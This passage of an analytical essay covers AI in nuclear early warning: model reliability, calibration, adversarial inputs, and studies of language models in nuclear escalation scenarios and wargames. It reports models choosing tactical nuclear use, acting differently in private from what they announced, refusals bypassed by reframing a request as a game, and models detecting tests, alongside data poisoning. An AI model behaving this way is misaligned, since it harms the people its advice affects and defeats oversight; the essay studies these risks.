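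Some of the difficulties of 1985 have eased. Computers are much faster, and private companies now control thousands of satellites at once, steer them away from collisions automatically and update their software in orbit. This is a closer precedent than the telephone network for running a large fleet. But these companies don't face an enemy trying to deceive their collision-avoidance software, and they can correct a mistake the next day.

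Most of Parnas's six reasons apply to Golden Dome unchanged. It has to handle more types of target than SDI, and the enemy still chooses the decoys. It must also join army, navy, air force and space systems that different contractors built and continue to change. General Michael Guetlein, whom Trump chose to lead the programme, compared the cooperation needed across the government to the Manhattan Project. The Eastport panel advised designing the weapons and their controlling software together, which is harder when many of the weapons already exist.

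Anyone who promises nearly 100 per cent success also gives up the best reply that supporters of missile defence made to Parnas, which was that a shield did not need to be nearly perfect. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system succeeds even 99 per cent of the time would take about 300 realistic interceptions without a miss, about 15 times as many tests as the present long-range system has had in 25 years. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office by about half. CNN reported that he did so partly because the office planned to oversee Golden Dome's tests.

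## Judging a trained model in place of a written program

The critics of the 1980s were mostly attacking programs with hand-written rules. Thompson's argument from unforeseen situations fits such programs well, because a program has no rule for the moon if its programmers forgot about it. To build a trained model, developers instead collect examples with known answers, such as satellite images labelled "missile" or "no missile". They then run a procedure that adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's answers match the labels as closely as possible. The finished model gives an answer for any image, including kinds its developers never anticipated.

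The best objection to Thompson and Smith is that a model that has learned general patterns can respond sensibly to situations nobody listed. The lack of a complete list is therefore no longer strong evidence that the system is unreliable.

### Sensible answers to new situations

In 2026, AI systems wrote machine-checked proofs of open mathematical problems. These proofs are strong evidence for this objection, because programmers could not have written in steps that no one yet knew.

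Weather forecasting is a closer comparison with missile warning, since it also starts from sensor data. *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Price and colleagues, 2024) describes GenCast, a model trained on weather records from 1979 to 2018 and tested on 2019. It was more accurate than the leading European forecasting system on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures. The weather never repeats exactly, so each forecast dealt with a new situation.

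Language models can also draw on background knowledge that older programs lacked. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight of them multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. In a small follow-up, the models could reject all the listed options and propose something else. In the arms-control scenarios, all 14 answers that rejected the listed options proposed cooperating under certain conditions. When the country in the question was China, a quarter of the answers mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Smith credited the officers in 1960 with this kind of knowledge, since they knew that Khrushchev was in New York.

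Trained models therefore weaken Thompson's conclusion that reliable automatic warning would never be possible, because a model can be right in a situation its designers did not list. But its answer in such a situation is still a guess, and how often such guesses are right depends on how closely the situations resemble the training data.

### Training without examples of an attack

GenCast's developers trained the weather model on 40 years of data, and forecasters can check a prediction the next day. No satellite has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack, so a model trained only on real records could score 100 per cent by outputting "no attack" every time.

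Real data are still useful for part of the task. Thousands of launches a year show what a rocket looks like to an infrared sensor, so a model can learn to tell rockets from sunlight. But they don't show hundreds of missiles rising together while an enemy jams the radars and attacks the satellites. Engineers have to simulate such an attack, so the training examples will be incomplete, as Thompson's list was.

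Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, separates detecting a launch from deciding whether it is a threat. AI may be good at detection, but judging the threat requires understanding the political and military situation. Even a perfect rocket detector would have reported the Norwegian research rocket of 1995, which was a real launch but not an attack.

Accuracy also falls when inputs differ even slightly from the training data. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) measured this using models that are now old. The models were tested on new photographs, gathered by following as closely as possible the method used to build ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Their accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Models that did better on the old photographs also did better on the new ones, so the progress was real, but the published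 scores were too high. A new generation of warning satellites could have a similar effect, because it would produce different images of the same missiles.

### Confidence in a wrong answer

A missed or false detection would do less harm if the model gave it low confidence. Many image models calculate their confidence in a way that makes this unreliable. The model gives each category a score s, and its confidence in category i is:

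e^(sᵢ) / (sum of e^(s) over all the categories)

Suppose a model can choose only among missile, aircraft and sunlight, and it gives the moon scores of 6, 1 and 0 for those categories. The formula then gives about 99 per cent confidence that the moon is a missile. The three shares must add up to 100 per cent, and the moon gets no share because the model has no category for it. The 99.9 per cent figure in accounts of the Thule alert had the same weakness.

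*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that the image models of the time were regularly overconfident. Dividing all the scores by a single number, chosen using separate test data, removed most of the overconfidence. In the example above, dividing by 2 lowers the confidence from 99 to 88 per cent. But the right number depends on the data, and nobody has data from a real attack to use in choosing it.

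### Inputs designed to mislead

An enemy can look for the inputs that a model handles worst. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained why these are often easy to find in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for a person to notice, and a model identified it as a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence.

A simplified model shows how this works:

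1. The model multiplies each of a million pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. A high total means "missile".
2. Every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001.
3. Random noise changes each pixel by 0.01, up or down. The effects mostly cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 0.01.
4. An attacker who knows the weights changes each pixel by the same 0.01, but always in the direction that raises the total. It moves by 10.

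The deliberate change has 1,000 times the effect of the random one, although it alters no pixel by a larger amount. Testing a model with random noise is therefore a poor guide to how well it will withstand an enemy.

An enemy can't normally edit the images from an American satellite, but it might burn flares or alter its rockets' exhaust. It would also need to know something about the model, so secrecy helps the defender. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, adds that an enemy might poison the training data. Mislabelled examples might teach the model to ignore a certain kind of missile, and ordinary tests would not reveal the flaw unless they included that kind.

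### What can be proved about a trained model

Mathematicians can prove some facts about trained models. Katz and colleagues did so in *Reluplex* (2017) for 45 small models from a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each had 300 artificial neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft. Because the inputs were physical quantities, the researchers could write a requirement for every case in which the other aircraft was far away and much slower, then prove that a model's output stayed within a set limit.

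An image has no comparable inputs. To prove that a model recognises missiles, engineers would first have to define which combinations of millions of pixel values show a missile. If they could write that definition, they would not need a trained model. They can still put a small written program around the model and prove facts about that program, such as that it blocks any alarm until the computers have predicted an impact.

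Leveson expected her objection to AI to hold for the foreseeable future, even with the newer safety methods she recommends. It does hold where the error rate must be very low, but realistic tests can support a claim of a moderate error rate for a trained model, just as they can for a written program. With a written program, proof and inspection can add assurance beyond what testing gives. A trained model's owners lose that added assurance and have to rely almost entirely on the tests.

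### How often language models contradict themselves

Published test results cover language models far better than missile detectors. The study by Jensen and colleagues is the largest on nuclear questions. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 questions. Each model answered each question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers across all models. In the escalation scenarios, the model had to recommend one of five actions: no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack.

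The test has no answer key, because experts disagree about what a leader should do. It measures how often a model gives the same answer when a question is repeated with the options in a different order. If we assume that each question has one right answer, this still gives a minimum error rate, because when five answers to a question are not all the same, at least one must be wrong.

| Model | Same answer all five times | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers | Minimum share of wrong answers |
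|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% | 6% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% | 11% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% | 15% |

Across all eight models, at least four of the five answers agreed on only 67 per cent of the escalation questions. On the other third, at least two of the five answers must be wrong, which raises the overall minimum error rate to about 18 per cent. Newer models have since superseded the American ones in the table, so these figures do not measure the best current systems.

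Some of the inconsistency comes from a setting that makes a model's word choice partly random. Operators could lower this setting, or take the majority of several answers, as in N-version programming. Either would make the answers more consistent, but not necessarily better. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, and it also recommended a nuclear attack most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

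The wording of the question also affected the answers. DeepSeek's share of nuclear threats and attacks rose by 8 percentage points when the researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. The choice of country had a larger effect, with the models choosing a nuclear threat or attack in an average of 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. This gap may be partly reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies, and the researchers do not call it bias.

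### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also let language models play out whole crises. The best-known early studies, from 2024, are now mainly of historical interest. Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they tested escalated conflicts between invented countries, in rare cases to nuclear war. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than human experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China.

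Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used later models, though developers have since replaced these too. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides:

1. assessed the situation and the opponent,
2. predicted the opponent's next action,
3. announced what they intended to do, and
4. chose an action in private, which could differ from the announcement.

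The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the game had a small chance of replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced learned of the change.

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of a game against itself. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, or something more severe, in 12 of the 14, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in nine. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule replaced its choice with a more severe one. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

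These rates are high, but they don't measure how often the same models would recommend a nuclear attack to a real government. Each game had a winner, no lives were at stake, and Payne ran no human players under the same rules for comparison. The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour is more informative. It used nuclear weapons in about one in six appearances in games without a deadline, and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause. Even so, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have expected it to be cautious.

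Payne also measured how well each model predicted its opponent's actions, taking the error as the distance between the predicted and actual action on a scale that reached 450 for the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. In games without a deadline, the average error was 85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. The worst predictions came just before a deadline. In one game, Gemini's output raised the possibility that GPT-5.2's empty threats were hiding preparations for a real strike. Gemini then predicted only another threat, and the game ended on that turn in all-out nuclear war.

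*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) isolates the effect of the question's language. Nine models read the same history of a crisis between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons, and chose its last move. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons, but all nine answered when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. A refusal in one test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave when someone words the request differently.

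Some models can also detect that they are being tested, so their behaviour in a test is a weaker guide to their behaviour in use.

### Reported uses in warning and planning

By the 1970s, according to Hays, American missile-warning satellites already matched infrared patterns automatically to separate missile exhaust from the background. Trained models extend this work. Agahi reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that would judge from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it was a missile, in order to reduce false tracks. Hays describes similar work to distinguish real threats from space debris and reflected sunlight, and experiments by the Missile Defense Agency on picking out missiles in cluttered data.

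Agahi suggests that AI could also look for odd patterns in sensor readings and warn operators of a faulty sensor. This would be useful, but the sensors were working in June 1980, so it would have caught that month's failed chip only if engineers had also applied it to NORAD's outgoing messages.

In the 2026 war against Iran, the American military used AI outside its nuclear forces to analyse intelligence and identify targets much faster. Agahi cites the strike of 28 February on a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning against relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. Bad intelligence can also mislead officers who work without AI, but a faster process leaves less time to find the mistake.

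Hays describes planning tools that might simulate an enemy's reactions during a crisis and point out options that officers had missed. The studies of language models apply most directly to this use. A tool that recommends a nuclear threat one time and restraint the next, given the same facts, could mislead officers who consulted it only once.

Other uses are much less dangerous. TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* reported in August 2026 that the Air Force wanted a single AI interface for maintenance records spread across about 60 systems. An error in that interface might delay a repair, but it would not produce a false warning of attack.

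Officials describe all this as support for people. Admiral Richard Correll, the present head of Strategic Command, included AI in a list of modernisation work, as quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. Hays reports that General Cotton, Correll's predecessor, promised the Senate in 2025 that people would take part in every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The American defence law for fiscal year 2025 states as policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out such decisions. Neither Hays nor Agahi reports any trained model that confirms an attack or orders a launch by itself, though much about these systems is secret.

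These statements allow wide use of AI in the steps before a decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* predicts that AI will appear first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. The harm a mistake can do there depends on what receives the model's output.

### A detector that reads a million images a day

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, has asked companies for AI that combines radar, satellite and intelligence data on space and missile threats. Its call for proposals, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, with responses due in September 2026, requires the software to deliver results within five seconds, attach a confidence score to its alerts, and send them either to analysts or into automated workflows. The call does not mention nuclear warning, but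 it shows how the same detector could either inform people or feed an automated process.

Suppose a detector classifies a million images a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong, or 100 a day. For simplicity, assume that every error is a false detection of a missile.

This is good performance if the detector is used to filter images for analysts. By Hayes's figures, the satellites record between 18 and 60 real launches a day, so the analysts would receive those and 100 false detections instead of a million images. At five minutes each, dismissing the false detections would take one analyst about eight hours, or one shift. The analysts would have to check each detection properly rather than trust the machine.

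A filter can also discard an image that shows a real missile, and no analyst would see that mistake. The owners can look for these errors by checking a random sample of the discarded images. By the rule of 3/n, 30,000 correct discards would support the conclusion that the error rate is no more than 1 in 10,000. Checking them would take a month at 1,000 images a day.

If the same detector triggers an action without a person checking first, it will act by mistake 100 times a day. To meet the target of one error in 5,000 years, it could misjudge only one image in 1.8 trillion, an error rate about 180 million times lower.

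A designer might instead require four detections in a row. If the errors were independent, four in a row would occur only about once in 27 million years, which easily meets the target. But errors in successive images of the same place often share a cause. If just one error in 100 begins a run of four or more, because sunlight keeps glinting off the same cloud, the detector will still trigger about once a day.

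A crisis would make both jobs harder. Suppose that crises take up 0.2 per cent of the time, and that the images then differ enough from the training data to raise the error rate to 1 in 100. The long-run average would rise only from 1 to 1.2 errors per 10,000 images. But on each day of a crisis, the detector would produce 10,000 false detections, and dismissing them would take more than 800 hours of analysts' time. The staff could keep up only by adding analysts or raising the threshold for a detection, and a higher threshold would make a missed attack more likely.

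## Relying on operators and organisations to catch errors

Governments usually deal with an unreliable warning computer by having people check its output before anyone acts on it. If a convincing false alert comes once a century, officers and leaders together must reject 49 of every 50 such alerts to keep mistaken launches to one every 5,000 years.

### The Soviet satellite alert of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile, and soon reported four more. The warnings came from Oko, a satellite network that the Soviet Union had only recently put into service. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in command, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Relations with the United States were very poor. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean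 airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board.

Chatham House, a London research institute, reconstructed Petrov's decision mainly from interviews he gave later. The computer gave the alert its highest reliability rating, and readings from other satellites seemed to match. Petrov had no confirmation from radar, which could detect warheads only about 15 minutes before they landed. He reported a false alarm, though he later said he had thought the odds were 50/50 and told the Sun Journal that he was "not even close to 100 percent" sure. He then waited about 15 minutes to find out whether any missiles would land.

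Petrov's training had taught him that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also knew that the military had rushed Oko into service, and he had spent several weeks debugging its main computer. Even the high reliability rating made him suspicious, because he believed the system was technically incapable of reaching it in those conditions. Programmers could have written a rule about the minimum size of an attack, but hardly one that accounted for the system having entered service too early.

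The small number of missiles Petrov saw was strong evidence of a false alert. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one real attack in 100 would begin with about five missiles from a single base, but that half of all false alerts would look like that. If an attack and a false alert were equally likely beforehand, seeing only five missiles would lower the probability of an attack from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent. Petrov was lucky that the error looked so unlike an attack. The same reasoning would have failed in November 1979, when NORAD's screens showed more than 200 missiles.

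*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) traced the alert to sunlight. The satellite viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, which normally reduced glare. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, a missile base in Montana and the satellite lined up, and high clouds probably reflected sunlight into the infrared sensor. The next year the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the same fields from a different angle. Chatham House reports that other satellites matched the false readings, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

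Accounts also differ on how much depended on Petrov. Forden and colleagues think the computer may already have sent its warning to the General Staff, because officers there seem to have called him for more information. At least three higher command centres would have assessed the alert, and Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions before launching. If Petrov had confirmed the alert, the leadership might have issued a preliminary command, but a launch would have required several more mistakes.

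### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators at Olenegorsk, in the Arctic, detected a large rocket rising from the coast of Norway. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. Norway had launched 607 research rockets since 1962, but this one was bigger than any of them, and on radar it resembled an American Trident missile fired from a submarine. The Norwegian foreign ministry had announced the launch in a letter five weeks earlier, but the letter never reached the radar crew.

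David Hoffman of the Washington Post described the response in an article reprinted in the Congressional Record's *NATO Expansion* (1998):

1. The operators feared a reprimand if they raised a false alarm. They also remembered the scandal of 1987, when a young German flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed in Red Square. They reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination.
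2. The general on duty preferred to pass the alert on rather than take the blame for a disaster.
3. The alert activated the three briefcases through which Russian leaders can authorise a nuclear launch. President Boris Yeltsin spoke by telephone with the other holders while they followed the rocket on their terminals.
4. Within minutes, officers concluded that the rocket was heading out to sea.

A Russian president who wanted to retaliate before American missiles landed would have had about eight minutes to decide. Petrov's argument about numbers was less reassuring here, because Russian officers feared that a single missile might explode at high altitude and blind their radars before a larger attack. The political situation was more reassuring, since Russia and the United States had agreed a year earlier to stop aiming their missiles at each other. The radar crew had not received the letter,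 which would have settled the matter at once.

Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects conflicting accounts of how dangerous the episode was. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age, while Podvig rated the danger at about 3 out of 10. Podvig thought it highly unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day, and plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the day after. They had reasons to publicise it, since the war in Chechnya was making the Russian military look weak and the officers who ran the warning system were resisting a takeover by another service. The Independent also found the official account "full of holes". Russian officials described a small rocket that was hard to detect, but the real one weighed about six tons.

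The dispute also affects Barrett and colleagues' estimate of the risk in calm periods, because Yeltsin's decision was the only case they used. If the alert never reached him, the estimate has no case to support it.

### When a human check works

A person can catch a computer's error only if they have enough time to look for other evidence. In 1995, Russian officers could watch the Norwegian rocket until its path became clear. A requirement to launch within two minutes would have forced them to act on the part of the flight that looked most like an attack.

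To catch an error, operators also need evidence that is independent of the faulty source. In 1979 and 1980, officers could compare NORAD's reports with data sent directly from the sensors. Forden and colleagues argue that American warning satellites have been most important for assuring leaders that nobody has launched missiles. Petrov had no independent evidence in time, so he had to judge whether the reported attack made sense.

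Officers also need the authority to disagree, and they are less likely to use it if their organisation punishes those who do. Investigators examined Petrov's conduct, and he believed they wanted to blame him instead of the designers. A longer chain of command is little help if officers at each level pass alerts upwards to protect themselves. Suppose four levels each have a 1 in 10 chance of accepting a false alert. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all four accept it is 1 in 10,000. If the upper three defer to the lowest, the chance remains 1 in 10.

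Good judgement can also depend on luck. In November 1983, Soviet forces raised their readiness during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer, advised against raising the readiness of American forces in response. Chatham House notes that standard procedure required him and his commander to alert their superiors. His restraint depended partly on missing information, because a reporting failure had kept some intelligence about the Soviet alert from the people who needed it. Perroots later wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised if he had known the alert's full scale.

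Operators can also cause a disaster by overriding a correct reading. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. An operator who can only veto alarms cannot launch an attack when the system has correctly found no threat, but may still veto a real alarm.

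### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine and too little on other evidence. People may overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning, or follow its advice when other information contradicts it.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how often people miss events that a computer fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty students operated a simulated aircraft, half of them with a computer that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the computer could be wrong but that the instruments on the same screen were always right. When the computer failed to announce six events, the students using it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. When it gave six wrong instructions, the students followed an average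 of 3.92.

Students with the computer still scored better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for those without it, because the computer was right often enough to outweigh the errors it caused. Telling students to distrust it was not enough. Most of them obeyed most of its wrong instructions, even though they thought it was about 82 per cent accurate when it was actually 94 per cent accurate.

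The bias tends to get worse as machines improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a machine raises a false alert one night in 1,000 and officers catch 90 per cent of them, so one gets through every 10,000 nights. Engineers then make the machine ten times more reliable, but the officers grow used to trusting it and catch only half of its false alerts. One now gets through every 20,000 nights, so the improvement has only halved the rate at which false alerts get past the officers.

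Recent studies have found similar errors with AI advisers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors averaged 73 per cent and the others 85 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

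Better displays can reduce the problem. In a later trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, half saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a coloured warning light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations. Three other language models supplied the ratings behind the light, so the light would give little protection against a mistake that all the models shared.

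How many errors people catch also depends on how much effort they put into checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people tried less hard when the AI was confident, though overall they gave its predictions too little weight because they overrated their own judgement. The policy that performed best let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and gave people the rest. That policy would be dangerous for missile warning, because the Soviet computer gave its false alert in 1983 the highest reliability rating.

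### How military users respond to AI advice

Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in 2025 and compared them with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university and were surveyed in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

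In the easier rounds, participants could check wrong advice against a picture guide. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when testing was still under way, whereas the public changed theirs about equally often in both cases.

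The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot establish this. In practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly. The public identified only 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference, but the groups also differed in other ways. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the military.

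The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This probably overstates their distrust because, judging by the number of trials, the count seems to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right.

Soldiers may be more cautious when lives are at stake. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a replica of an AI targeting system on Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), two experiments with 2,015 participants found strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence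 officers. Giving participants more detail removed the difference.

These results are evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically approve whatever a computer recommends. But reluctance to approve a strike is different from skill at spotting a wrong recommendation. An officer who doubts every alert equally will reject more real alerts as well as more false ones.

These experiments show why nobody should assume that one person will catch 98 per cent of errors, although none of them reproduces a nuclear alert, in which officers would have far stronger reasons to hesitate. If two officers each accepted 8 per cent of false alerts and judged independently, they would both accept the same false alert only about 0.6 per cent of the time. In practice, a second person may add much less. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that two-person crews were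 as likely as people working alone to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions. Training about the bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but did not reduce missed events.

### Perrow and Sagan on normal accidents

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examined accidents involving cars, airliners and American air defences, and concluded that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and procedures. Sociologists have long disagreed about how far such measures can prevent accidents.

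Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people manage them. These systems are complex, so small faults can interact in ways that nobody expected and operators cannot quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads rapidly to the next, with little time or slack for recovery.

Perrow's main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Because of misleading readings on other instruments, the operators thought the reactor held too much water and reduced the emergency cooling. Each of their actions made sense given what they believed, but together these actions allowed part of the core to melt.

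He also argued that managers of such systems face a dilemma, because complexity requires people on the spot who can investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires central control and rehearsed obedience. Petrov's position illustrates this, since the Soviet command needed him both to report within minutes and to question the machine.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, applied Perrow's theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose them as a hard test because they had never had an accidental nuclear explosion or war and seemed to be well managed. He found a long list of dangerous incidents, many of them during the Cuban missile crisis. On 28 October 1962, for example, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida, and NORAD learned that the report was false when no explosion followed. The operators had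 been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite appeared over the horizon, and they confused the two.

Sagan also found that safety measures could create new dangers. In the 1960s an armed B-52 regularly circled above the radar station at Thule so that its crew could report whether the station was still there if contact with it failed. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the station. If a bomb had exploded and destroyed the station, American commanders would have lost contact with both the station and the bomber, and other sensors would have detected a nuclear explosion, which together would have looked convincingly like a Soviet attack.

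Sagan added a political argument to Perrow's technical one. Military organisations value readiness as well as safety, and their officers want to protect their careers and their services. Officers may therefore blame an operator for a design fault, keep an incident secret, or describe it as proof that the safeguards worked, which prevents others from learning from it.

Soviet and Russian cases fit this pattern. The public learned nothing of the 1983 alert until the 1990s. Petrov thought that rewarding him would have required the military to punish the system's designers, who included leading scientists. In 1997 Defence Minister Igor Rodionov warned Yeltsin in a letter that nobody could guarantee the reliability of Russia's nuclear control systems. According to the Congressional Record, Yeltsin told him he should not have said so. The security service investigated a retired colonel who publicly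 agreed with Rodionov.

### Organisations with very few accidents

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began from the opposite observation, that some organisations run complex and dangerous systems every day with remarkably few disasters. They studied air traffic control, an electricity company and American aircraft carriers, and looked for what these "high-reliability organisations" had in common.

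*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) described aircraft carrier crews who launched and landed aircraft within seconds of one another on a crowded deck, although many of the sailors were very young and much of the crew changed every year. Several people watched each landing, and even junior sailors could stop one if they saw danger. During busy periods, authority moved from the most senior person to whoever knew most about the problem. This responds directly to Perrow's dilemma, because the same organisation switched between central command and local judgement as conditions changed.

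The researchers also found that crews rewarded people for reporting mistakes. In a well-known case, a sailor reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. Commanders diverted airborne aircraft until the crew found it. The next day they praised the sailor at a ceremony, which was very different from how Petrov's superiors treated him.

Long-term records show that organisations can learn. Serious accidents in American naval aviation fell from more than 50 per 100,000 flight hours in the early 1950s to fewer than three in the mid-1990s, although part of this fall came from better aircraft and ships rather than better organisation.

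Sagan presented the Berkeley group as optimists who believed that good management could prevent accidents. La Porte objected in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that his group had described how some organisations achieved unusual reliability, without promising that others could copy them or that accidents would never happen. He emphasised that this reliability depended on demanding conditions, including generous resources, constant training and outsiders who watched closely for failures.

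Nuclear warning centres meet some of these conditions. Their crews assess thousands of real launches a year and hold frequent exercises. But an aircraft carrier's crew learns within seconds whether a landing succeeded, and the navy learns from the crashes that still occur. No warning crew has had a nuclear attack to learn from, and secrecy prevents most outsiders from observing the crews' work.

### What would tell the two schools apart

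The two views are hard to test because each can explain almost any outcome. Believers in normal accidents can say that a safe organisation has not had its accident yet, while believers in high reliability can say that an organisation that had an accident was not a high-reliability one. To avoid this, researchers would have to classify organisations before looking at their accidents, and then compare accident rates.

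Frederick Wolf tried to test part of Perrow's theory in *Operationalizing and Testing Normal Accident Theory in Petrochemical Plants and Refineries* (2001). He measured the complexity of American refineries and found that the more complex ones had more accidental releases of dangerous substances. A fuller test would also measure the quality of management. The results would favour the Berkeley group if well-managed complex plants were as safe as simple ones, and Perrow if they still had more accidents.

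Too few nuclear warning systems exist for such a comparison, but researchers could examine whether the same mistakes recur. Crews mistook test data for a real attack in 1962, in 1979 and twice in March 1980. This supports Sagan's view that the organisation learned poorly. But the unit NORAD created to separate tests from live warnings has reported no such incident since, which supports the Berkeley group.

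Counting serious alerts is a weak test of whether training has reduced errors. The United States had six between 1977 and 1983. Suppose new training was meant to halve that rate, and three occurred in the next seven years. Even if the training had changed nothing, there would be about a 15 per cent chance of seeing three or fewer. Outsiders would also need to trust that the military had disclosed every case.

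### The record without an accidental nuclear war

There has been no mistaken nuclear launch in the 66 years since 1960. By the rule for failure-free tests, this record rules out only rates above about one mistaken launch in 22 years. The table compares four possible yearly risks. The last column assumes that an observer in 1960 gave each a 25 per cent chance of being correct, then revised those beliefs after 66 years without a mistaken launch.

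| Yearly risk | Chance of 66 years without a mistaken launch | Chance of a mistaken launch in the next 50 years | Revised belief in this risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 92% | 1% |
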